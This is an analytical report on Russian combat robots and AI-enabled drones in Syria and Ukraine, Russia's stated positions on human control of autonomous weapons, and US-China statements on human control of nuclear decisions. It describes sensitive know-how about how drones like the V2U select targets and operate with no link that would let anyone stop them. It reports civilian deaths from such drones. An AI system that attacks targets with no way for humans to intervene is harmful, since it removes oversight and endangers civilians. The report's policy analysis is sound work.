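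These faults were failures of communications, sensors and machinery in a vehicle that a person was steering, not bad decisions by software. The trial is therefore evidence of how Russia tests a remote-controlled weapon, but only indirect evidence of how it would test one that chose its own targets.

Some of the faults might have been visible earlier. Bendett points out that in a published test-range video, the robot fires its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary. The range was a large field with a few obstacles, so it was poorly suited to testing how buildings affect a radio signal.

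Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not perform their tasks in conventional combat, and he expected that to remain true for another 10 to 15 years. Theorists in *Military Thought* later repeated this forecast for autonomous robots. Until then, Anisimov wanted to use such machines once, preferably from a fixed position, against well-defended targets. He also wanted repair crews to stay close by and robots never to fight alone, because a breakdown would endanger the mission.

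Later reports of these results should be read with care. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives the control range as 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings. That is roughly a tenth of the original figure, and the kind of building is wrong. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* describes a critique by the British company BAE Systems. The critique probably draws on Anisimov's talk and should not count as independent confirmation, because its detection limit of 1.25 miles matches his two kilometres and it also criticises the lack of stabilisation.

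### What officials and the industry said

Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said in March 2018 that serial production of combat robots might start that year, as Bendett reported in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (2018). Anisimov gave his talk a few weeks later.

In May, shortly before the Uran-9 was due to appear in the Victory Parade, Deputy Defence Minister Yuri Borisov confirmed that Russia had tested it in Syria. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported the ministry's view that the Uran-9 and the mine-clearing Uran-6 had both proved themselves there. Bendett translates the ministry's phrase as "well-proven", but the Russian is closer to the stronger "performed excellently". Another, more cautious ministry statement, quoted in Zee News' *Russia tests its armed robot Uran-9 in Syria*, described the weapons in the parade as either in service or in "trial operation".

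In September an industry source told the defence publisher Jane's that the robot had shown "high performance" in Syria. According to C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018), the same source said engineers were working to improve its range, response time and data bandwidth. Short control range was among the worst problems Anisimov found, and the other two improvements would also help an operator struggling to control the robot. The upgrades therefore fit his account better than they fit the source's praise.

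Outsiders can rarely compare the ministry's statements with figures from the field. They can in this case because a researcher from the ministry's own institute gave such figures a month before the ministry made its statement.

Even so, the Uran-9 trial is only one case. Bendett notes that the Russian military said it had tested nearly 200 types of weapon in Syria. Anisimov's talk doesn't show whether the institute judged the others as strictly, whether its findings usually reach the people who decide on purchases, or why he could present these findings in public. Other trials may have gone better, or gone worse and stayed secret.

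### Adoption

In January 2019, nine months after the talk, the head of the Kalashnikov company, Vladimir Dmitriev, announced that the army had accepted the Uran-9 into service. The first production lot was almost complete, according to Military Periscope (2019). Army Guide's *Uran-9 Combat Robots began to enter into service in the Armed Forces* reports that Dmitriev expected the Uran-9 to become the basis for a family of robots.

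Army Recognition's *Russian Uran-9 combat UGV to complete trials in 2020* (2020) notes that the Uran-9 had entered service while various trials were still under way. In December 2020, almost two years after the robot was accepted, the commander of the Ground Forces, Oleg Salyukov, said that state trials of an improved version would finish that year. In April 2021 officials told Shoigu that another five sets, or 20 robots, were ready for delivery. It is unclear how many robots reached units in total.

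Anisimov's criticism did not stop the robot's adoption, and there is no sign that it caused much delay. The findings may well have influenced the modifications, but their publication need not have played any part in that, because the institute belongs to the ministry and could have passed on its results without a conference.

A more charitable explanation is that the army may have accepted the robot early so that ordinary units could learn to use it while engineers improved it. That would fit the continuing trials, but not the claim that the robot had already performed excellently. The units would also need to know about the faults. An officer who plans to have a robot fire from two kilometres away needs to know that he may lose control of it after 500 metres. Nobody has published results for the improved version, so it is impossible to say how many faults the engineers fixed.

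### Missing from Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the army strong reason to use a working armed robot, but Kohanets reports in *From Hype to Humiliation* no verified combat use of the Uran-9 there. Kohanets also reports no public export contract, although Myanmar's military leaders had watched demonstrations. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) found that the robot had disappeared from view.

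Both are Ukrainian outlets with an interest in reporting Russian failures, and a lack of footage does not prove that no Uran-9 entered Ukraine. But soldiers on both sides film the war constantly, and a 12-tonne robot with a cannon would be hard to miss. The Uran-6 did appear in the war, clearing mines in Mariupol, where Russia lost one.

The absence is more consistent with Anisimov's forecast than with the ministry's praise, though unreliability may not be the only reason. Russia may have had too few of the robots to matter, or commanders may have thought them too large and expensive to expose to cheap attack drones. Russian engineers have also packed an old T-55 tank with up to three tonnes of explosives and sent it towards Ukrainian positions, a crude version of the robot Anisimov recommended, which would attack a defended position once.

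Russian units now use smaller robots, mostly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and clear mines. Volunteers from the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude developed the best known, the tracked Kurier. Ukrainska Pravda obtained internal Russian military documents that describe running-gear faults in the Kurier and another model, the Bogomol, which lead to overheating and electronic failures. The robots also have trouble moving in rain, and their cameras and batteries malfunction. Many of these problems resemble those Anisimov reported in the Uran-9. According to one document, a ground robot covers an average of three kilometres a week.

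### How a lost link becomes an argument for autonomy

Communication is still the hardest of these problems to fix. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al., 2021) describes three ways of dealing with a link that fails among buildings. The robot can trail a wire, which may get caught. A drone overhead can relay the signal, unless the enemy shoots it down. Or the robot can act by itself.

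Some Russian specialists have seen advantages in robots that can act without a link to an operator. Thomas describes a 2019 article in *Military Thought* that lists the advantages of autonomous ground robots: they would resist jamming much better, their range would depend only on their power supply, and they would need fewer operators. The article does not discuss any disadvantages. In February 2019 experts at Anisimov's institute recommended giving military robots "intellectual systems" that make decisions about movement and the use of equipment, including weapons. The recommendation shows that specialists inside the Defence Ministry were proposing robots that fire independently. Thomas takes it to mean that the ministry itself supported them, which goes too far because a research institute's recommendation is not an order.

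Losing the radio link is a good reason to let a robot drive itself, but a much weaker reason to let it shoot. If a Uran-9 lost contact behind an apartment block, a program could make it hold its fire and retrace its route until the signal returned, and engineers could test this by switching off the radio. To keep fighting, the robot would have to tell an enemy position from a family at a window, using the same sensors that gave false signals in Syria. Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems of such robots. Autonomous firing would end the dependence on the radio, but it would make sensor errors more dangerous, because an operator with a working link has at least a chance of noticing a false alarm.

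Allik and colleagues nevertheless thought Russia might give machines more "kill authority" than its theorists suggested. They cited poor communication links in towns, the wish to fight faster than soldiers can, and what they called Russia's persistent disregard for civilian casualties.

Outsiders have seen no sign of this on the ground. Russian units controlled their robots through Starlink satellite terminals until February 2026, when most lost access and had to go back to radio. Since then they have set up chains of repeaters, sent small drones along as escorts and laid fibre-optic cable, which can break. In a few cases an operator has climbed in and driven the robot, which defeats the purpose of using one. All of these methods keep a person in control, whereas some Russian attack drones now home in on a target by themselves after losing their link.

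## Russia's 2022 military AI concept and its drones in Ukraine

The Russian Defence Ministry has had a policy on weapons with AI since 2022, but it does not appear to have published the text. Outsiders have to infer what the policy might require from statements by Russian officials and diplomats, then compare that with the wreckage of Russian drones in Ukraine.

### What is public of the concept

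The clearest official reference to the concept is a sentence in Russia's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, in which Russia states that in 2022 it adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use "Weapons Systems with AI Technologies". The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on how Russian forces observe the laws of war, which suggests that the concept deals at least partly with legal compliance, but Russia doesn't quote any of it. Puranen and Kukkola also mention the concept, citing a 2023 work by Shakirov rather than the document itself.

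The concept's title and year are public, but its principles and any provisions on human control, responsibility or testing are not. Even the full text might not specify when a drone may attack, because Russian official concepts usually set out aims and principles and leave detailed orders to other documents.

Officials spoke about military AI in 2022 without describing the concept. TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022) quotes Vasily Yelistratov, head of the ministry's AI directorate, as saying that AI is "present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones". A year earlier, Burenok had complained about people who use the term "AI" this loosely. If the concept also uses it this loosely, its rules must cover both ordinary guided missiles and drones that search for their own targets, so they are probably very general.

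That December, Vladimir Putin called for more AI at all levels of military decision-making. According to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022), he also said that weapons that operate quickly and almost automatically had proved the most efficient. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 will make wide use of AI, but that programme is secret too.

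Civilian law is unlikely to fill the gap. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, April 2026) describes a draft AI law that the Russian government put forward for discussion in March 2026. The draft exempts defence and security. It also doesn't list the decisions that only a person may make, as Glukhov, the military lawyer, wanted legislators to do.

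### What Russia means by human control

Russia has explained its views most fully in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Russia's papers for these talks are separate from the 2022 concept, but a government has good reason to keep its diplomats' positions consistent with those of its Defence Ministry.

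In 2021, the Russian Federation committed itself to human control over autonomous weapons however advanced they become. Its submission of 2024 explains how a state can exercise that control:

- make the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limit the types of target;
- limit how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates;
- intervene in time and deactivate it;
- test it in a real operating environment;
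- let only trained people operate it;
- supervise its production and its disposal.

Russia adds that each state should choose the methods for itself and that control need not be direct.

Most of these methods apply before launch. Suppose an engineer limits a drone to attacking tracked vehicles within a square five kilometres wide during a 30-minute flight. By Russia's account, people control the drone throughout the flight even if nobody is watching it. A drone that may attack only tracked vehicles on an empty steppe is much less dangerous than one that may attack anything that moves in a town. But the list also includes factory supervision, which does not affect whether a particular strike is a mistake.

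Russia set one firmer condition in 2024 and again in 2025, which was that the control system should allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to change how the weapon is operating and, if necessary, deactivate it. Allowing an upper-level control system to do this weakens the condition somewhat, because that system could be another computer.

Russia assigns responsibility more clearly than most of its military authors do. The official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible, and should know how the weapon works. Developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their own decisions. Burenok had doubted that a commander could fairly be held responsible for a machine he cannot control.

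Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves a large gap, however. In 2024, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. The Defence Ministry's working definition, given in a 2018 Russian paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, also excluded munitions. A drone that destroys itself by exploding on its target is arguably a munition, and a soldier who sets its search area is arguably an operator. On that reading, the definition covers none of the attack drones that Russia flies in Ukraine.

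SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, objects even to the word "lethal", because it describes a weapon's use and effect, while the talks are about its design. The same objection applies to "other than ordnance", because a drone's software picks a target the same way whether the drone explodes or drops a bomb and flies home.

### The dispute over a treaty

Russia argues that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks, whatever weapon a soldier uses. In a June 2026 working paper, it adds that these duties fall on people, not machines, so AI does not leave a gap in the law. Russia also relies on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law.

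Russia's other reasons are more political. It considers a ban premature because states have not agreed on a definition. It fears that Western standards of "responsible" use would let the leading countries write rules that suit themselves and hold back everyone else. It also expects AI to protect civilians by hitting targets more accurately and preventing errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

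Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* records that the United Kingdom, like Russia, considered existing law suitable for regulating these weapons, though it wanted more work on how to use them responsibly. Given the British position, the campaign Stop Killer Robots seems to have been too sweeping when it wrote that every proposal at the July 2022 session except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations.

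Many states want new law on autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 describes wide support for a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some of these weapons and regulate the others. Pakistan saw a clear case for a legal instrument, and the State of Palestine wanted to ban systems that target people directly. Seven European countries, including France and Germany, submitted a joint paper. Article 36 warns that these proposals differ widely despite sharing the "two-tier" label.

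Russia's own list of controls is a good argument against its claim that existing law is enough. The law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an officer who launches a drone that will choose a target half an hour later does not know what it will attack. Whether he has obeyed the law depends on the size of the search area, how long the drone could stay there and what it was allowed to hit. Existing law sets no figures for any of these. A treaty could require the limits that Russia treats as optional, at least for systems that nobody can call back after launch.

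Russia also argues that AI weapons can make fewer errors than people. This is a claim about reliability, and only trials could confirm it. Yet a Russian paper from June 2026 calls it inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the talks, on the grounds that such categories are subjective and not legal. The same paper lists greater reliability as both a method of human control and an advantage of AI. Russia may mean only that these words should not become legal tests. But it accepts proportionality as a legal test, and proportionality is much more subjective than the number of wrong targets in 1,000 trials.

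Russia correctly notes that Article 36 does not prescribe how a state should review a weapon or require it to publish the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Russia has reviewed a given drone, or what its lawyers asked.

Russia has some reason to distrust rules that a few countries write for everyone, particularly at summits with limited invitations, but much less reason to distrust a treaty negotiated in the CCW, where it could veto any unfair clause. CSIS notes that even China has repeatedly stressed the need for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions.

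The veto has kept the results modest. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023) reports that the main conclusion in May 2023 was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which was already true of every weapon. On the last day, observer states, international organisations and campaigners had to leave the meeting at Russia's insistence.

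### Lancet and Molniya: a person chooses the target

Most of the evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukraine's armed forces and the specialists who work with them. They have the wreckage, but they also have an interest in stressing the danger the drones pose and the Western parts they contain. CSIS cross-checked Russian documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The functions controlled by software differ a good deal among the main types of drone.

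| Weapon | Who chooses the target | If the link fails | Can a human stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | People at a ground station | An onboard aid may finish the approach | Before the final approach, then unclear |
| Molniya, standard version | An operator, who locks on to it | It keeps following the object | Only while the link works |
| V2U with a modem, mid-2025 | An operator or the software | The software may carry on | Only while the link works |
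| V2U without a modem, late 2025 | Very probably the software | It has no link to lose | No |
| Molniya with an AI computer, July 2026 | The software, according to Ukrainian examiners | The software may carry on | Only if a link is working |
| Geran with stored terrain images | A planner, before launch | It flies on to the planned place | Only if it carries a working link |
| Geran with a radar seeker | A planner sets the type, the seeker finds a radar | It keeps homing | Only if it carries a working link |

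The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before it dives on a target and explodes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has structural links to the Kalashnikov company. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where people select a target and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. During the final approach, the operator can switch on an aid called "Ira", which one Lancet operator said "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults in energy installations.

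In this sequence, people choose the target and the software determines how the drone hits it. CSIS does not report whether an operator can take back control after switching on the aid, but this would be impossible if jamming had already cut the link.

The company also says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which might suggest that software now steers the whole final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage doubted this because the flight path looked like that of a drone flown by a person.

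Volunteers designed the Molniya ("Lightning"), a foam and plywood drone that first cost about $300, compared with a common estimate of $50,000 for a Lancet. The operator finds a target through the camera and locks on to it. The software then follows an object that moves and stands out from its background, and the drone continues its attack if it loses its link to the operator.

The standard Molniya does not recognise what it is following. If the operator locks on to a military truck and the truck passes behind a bus, the drone may start following the bus instead. The operator can correct this only while the link works.

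This simpler form of homing is also much more common. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches, and says that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions. So in a large share of these attacks, a person approves the strike but may then become unable to cancel it.

### V2U: the software searches

Russia first used the V2U drone in February 2025, in the Sumy region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) summarises the findings that Ukraine's military intelligence published that June. The drone carried satellite and inertial navigation, and an operator could also control it manually through the mobile phone network. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that its modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. When jamming blocks satellite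 signals, the drone can probably navigate by comparing its camera images with terrain photographs loaded before launch.

Ukrainian intelligence also claimed that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, using a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by the American company Nvidia. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautioned that this ability depends on how well the developers have trained the software. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with the operator.

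Later wreckage weakened that sceptical view. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. Ukrainian forces therefore could not jam the later drones' communications, and Russian operators could not call off an attack.

CSIS considers a fully autonomous system likely because the drones have no modem, carry enough computing power, and have been seen selecting targets. The missing modem alone would not prove that the software chooses the target, since a drone can also fly without a link to coordinates entered beforehand. CSIS reports that the drones run YOLOv5, a widely available program for finding objects in images. It also says that the drone works from contrast, shape and motion and does not classify what it sees, which is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally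 gives each object a label such as "truck" or "person". Those labels are important for determining whether the designers told the drone to look for people.

The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, said seven drones detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Coloured markings on the wings apparently helped the drones recognise one another. If the software chose the targets, Long War Journal suggests that it may be unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them.

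CSIS treats the incident as evidence of autonomous group decisions. The incident is weaker evidence than the autumn wreckage because V2Us still had modems that summer, so a Russian operator watching through one of the cameras could have chosen the market.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times report based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that Russian operators had launched the drone and that an experimental AI system had guided the attack. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found a Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition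 software.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from fully autonomous targeting by a Russian drone. Three months earlier, CSIS had written of civilian casualties from the V2U. The Zaporizhzhia case differs mainly in its evidence, because examiners had the drone's software as well as the outcome of the strike.

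If a drone's software is readable, investigators can see which kinds of object it recognises and whether it contains any rule for breaking off an attack. They can also run it on thousands of photographs of petrol stations, queues of cars and army depots and count its mistakes, which would give the kind of error rate missing from the Russian journal articles on AI reliability. This would not show whether an operator was still connected in the last seconds of an attack and could have stopped the drone.

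### Geran: longer range and more computing

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range attack drone. In its basic form, it flies to coordinates that a planner enters before launch, and no one needs to steer it. The AI that Russia has added so far mostly helps it reach its target.

Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that Gerans can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, in a study of Russian long-range weapons written with the Ukrainian site AIN, notes that American Tomahawk missiles already matched camera images with stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s. The planner still chooses the target, and this kind of navigation does not correct a mistake in the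 planner's coordinates.

Other additions do affect which target the drone attacks. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reports that Russia has begun to put passive radar seekers on Geran-2 drones, which detect the signals of air-defence radars and guide the drone to them. A planner decides that the drone should attack radars, and the seeker determines which one. Missiles have done this for decades without machine learning, so the label "AI" is a poor guide to whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

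A Ukrainian military official has claimed that the MS001, a Shahed variant, is a digital predator that identifies targets on its own (Tyson, *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). Nvidia replied that its modules are consumer products that it does not sell in Russia or design for military use.

An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module in a drone is weak evidence of what the drone does. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia now uses Orins in several types of strike weapon. Ukrainian intelligence found one in the new S-71 cruise missile, but wrote only that this may indicate the use of AI. The same computer can match terrain images, follow a truck that an operator has chosen or search a town for trucks. To tell these uses apart, an examiner needs the software or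 a good record of how the weapon behaved.

### Testing at the front

Russian developers learn much of what they know about these drones by using them. TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022) reports that Yelistratov said in August 2022 that his department was already receiving feedback from the war to make weapons "more efficient and smarter".

Volunteer engineers built the first Molniya drones in garages and stayed in close contact with the soldiers who flew them. Reports of their use in battle began in May 2024. When the drone proved useful, the state paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over manufacturing. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with garage-level development.

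Some volunteers now help to choose weapons as well as build them. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, trains drone operators in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. In August 2025, it agreed with Kalashnikov to evaluate independent developers' designs and pick those worth mass-producing. The Defence Ministry created its own specialist drone unit, Rubicon, in August 2024. Rubicon's operators both fight and teach, so a tactic that works in one sector can spread quickly to another.

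This system is good at testing whether a drone can fly through jamming and hit something, but much worse at testing whether it hit the right target. A volunteer engineer whose drone destroys a van can show his sponsors a success, and he has little reason to find out who owned the van.

Russia may be launching enough V2U drones to test their AI's reliability seriously. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that it was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day and training their AI in the process. At 40 a day, that makes 1,200 flights in a month, a sample few proving grounds could match. If observers checked every flight and found no serious error, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about one in 400. They would have to record what each drone hit and judge whether it was a lawful target, and no source describes Russian developers doing this for the V2U.

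Removing the modem made such checks harder, because the drone can no longer send back even its last pictures. Ukrainian experts told CSIS about a reconnaissance version of the V2U that carries extra batteries in place of the warhead and lands by parachute. Developers could use its recordings to train the software, but the recordings would not show what an armed version would have attacked.

Retraining can also put software into use before any testing institute has examined it. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, offers a system called Mushtra-E that collects images from a user's own drones, retrains the recognition software and loads the new version. One version of the system is intended for units in the field. CSIS found that Kronshtadt's claims often exceeded what its products could do, so it is unclear how many units have the system. Where it works as advertised, a unit could fly with software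 created only days earlier.

Formal evaluation does not seem to be keeping pace. A draft Russian strategy includes plans for more test ranges and a national certification system for drones with AI, but according to CSIS, the state decides to mass-produce a design after it has worked in battle. A Defence Ministry institute did count the Uran-9's breakdowns during a trial, though the army then adopted it anyway. Nobody has published comparable Russian figures for the V2U or the Molniya, though Russia may have secret ones. Fast trials at the front have plainly produced drones that fly better under jamming, but such trials are a poor substitute for the "readiness criteria" and "comprehensive tests at all life cycle stages" that Russia recommended to the UN in 2025.

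### Whether practice breaks the policy

No one can show that a drone violates the 2022 concept without knowing what the concept requires. The drones can only be judged against Russia's public statements, and most of them are consistent with those. People choose the target for a Lancet or a standard Molniya, and a planner chooses it for a Geran that follows stored images. Russia's stated position allows control through limits set in advance, so a drone can lose its link on the final approach and still comply.

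The V2U without a modem is harder to reconcile with Russia's statements. Russia wrote in 2025 that the control system of an AI weapon should allow an operator or a higher-level system to intervene and deactivate it. A drone that cannot receive a signal does not allow this. The exception for ordnance does not apply, because it belongs to the 2024 definition of lethal autonomous weapons, while the 2025 statement covers all weapons with AI. Russia could reply that a limited search area is also a form of control, but then its statement about intervention would have no effect. If the Ukrainian examinations are correct, Russia has used at least one weapon that does not fit its own description of human control.

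Much of the remaining policy is so loose that no drone could violate it. Russia's list of ways to exercise human control includes improving a weapon's fault tolerance and testing it in a real operating environment, so launching 40 experimental drones a day at the Ukrainian front would count as human control.

The statement on responsibility has more substance. Under it, the official who sent the Molniya towards Zaporizhzhia is answerable for the three deaths, even if software picked the petrol station, and is expected to understand how the drone works. CSIS reports that some contract soldiers reach the front after three weeks of training, while Archangel's courses for operators last two to three months. Trainees might learn to launch the drone in that time, but they don't learn much about a recognition program that its developers are still changing.

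Russia's wording on intervention had weakened by June 2026. Its working paper that month lists timely intervention and deactivation among several "possible methods" of control, and no longer states that a weapon's control system should provide for them. The paper refers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles, so Russia has not formally withdrawn the condition, and the change may be a drafting accident. But it came about seven months after Ukrainians began to recover V2Us that nobody could switch off.

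## Human control of nuclear weapons in Chinese and Russian statements

Neither China nor Russia rules out conventional weapons that choose their own targets. But in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, publicly agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that agreement, and it inherited from the Soviet Union Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a retaliatory nuclear strike.

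### The statement in Lima

When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to the readout, they also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about human control.

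The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, though the surrounding sentences make the meaning clear. It doesn't define "control" or "decision" either. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes the two leaders as agreeing that AI should never have the power to decide to start a nuclear war. That is a stronger promise than the one in the original sentence, which only affirms a need.

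The statement has no legal force. It is a sentence in two summaries of a conversation, with no signed text, inspections or penalty for ignoring it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which discusses an earlier failed American attempt, considered even a nonbinding statement an ambitious goal, partly because the two governments had hardly talked about military AI. The United States had already promised on its own to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so the main change in Lima was that China said the same. Brookings credits the statement to five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which it helped convene.

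### Follow-up by December 2026

In May 2026, eighteen months later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, urged the Trump administration to reaffirm the sentence. It also called for experts from both sides to work out what human control would mean in practice (CNAS, 2026). Donald Trump visited Beijing that month and said he had received a very positive response on "denuclearization". The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control (Arms Control Today, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

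Xi went to Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. A working crisis line would let a government that has received a warning of attack ask the other side about it, though neither step is specifically about nuclear weapons. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi also told Trump they could continue their dialogue on AI and prevent its misuse together.

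Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

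This is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional war, but it is also weaker. A nuclear strike is surely a major military action, yet a person can be "involved" in one without controlling it, for example by typing in a code that a program has requested. Bessent's remarks are also one minister's description of a private conversation, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

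Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on the day of that meeting. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI or human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. If the dialogue happens, it would be an obvious place to extend the Lima sentence to Russia.

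### Chinese authors on warning and command

Jingdong Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, surveys what Chinese military and civilian authors have written about AI and nuclear weapons. Yuan, who teaches at the University of Sydney, finds that they expect AI to improve early warning, reconnaissance and the advice commanders receive. The same authors list four dangers in nuclear command:

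- errors that nobody can predict or explain;
- miscalculation, because faster systems leave leaders less time;
- escalation that nobody intended, because leaders rely on data analysis that an enemy has corrupted;
- the risks of autonomous weapons themselves.

Some of the sources describe how the corruption might happen. An enemy could disguise its mobile missile launchers or change their design so that recognition software misses them. It could also contaminate the images used to train the software. Other Chinese writers on military AI also worry about contaminated training data, but the consequences are worse here than firing a shell at a decoy tank, because a program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could start a nuclear war.

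Other Chinese authors worry more about American AI than about China's own. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to retaliate, and many survive by moving or hiding. Ding and Jiang, in a 2025 article that Yuan cites, discuss how American military AI could affect this deterrent. If software could find mobile launchers and submarines by combining satellite images with other data, the United States might destroy many of them with conventional missiles, and better missile defences might stop some of the remaining missiles. China would then have reason to fire earlier in a crisis, which would make a false warning more dangerous.

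Officers could also misread an attack on equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share. During a war over Taiwan, an attacker might strike a radar or communications centre that serves both, intending only to weaken the conventional forces. Software in Beijing could correctly detect the attack, but officers would still have to guess its purpose.

Yuan finds some agreement among Chinese experts that nuclear states show no clear intention of giving AI control of the weapons themselves, and that overall stability can last. States can still protect their missiles by hardening silos, hiding launchers and building more than they need. Yuan also reports that trust in AI remains fairly low and that Chinese analysts stress human intervention.

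This evidence is uneven. The authors range from contributors to missile journals to researchers at Tsinghua University, and some of the articles are from 2018 or 2019. Yuan cites only two articles for the list of dangers and the claim of low trust. One footnote for the claim that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis contains only the words "Chinese sources here", evidently a placeholder the author never replaced. The next footnote cites Ding and Jiang, so the fear is real, but a reader cannot tell how widespread it is.

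Yuan finds little public information about how far the PLA has brought AI into nuclear command, and no detailed Chinese discussion of it. One passage describes nuclear command systems as increasingly reliant on expert systems and deep learning, without specifying whose systems these are. Chinese authors are freer to describe American and Russian programmes.

The closest thing to an official rule is in China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" in military uses of AI and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. That fits the Party's insistence on commanding the armed forces, and it seems to go beyond the Lima sentence because it covers weapons of every kind. But early-warning radars and programs that report the number of incoming missiles to the Central Military Commission are not weapons, so the call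 for human control may not cover them.

### Russian plans for warning and decision support

Russia's published nuclear deterrence policy, which Putin renewed in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. One of the circumstances in which he may use them is when Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at it or its allies. His decision would then depend on data that machines collect and increasingly interpret, and the policy sets no test for when such data are reliable.

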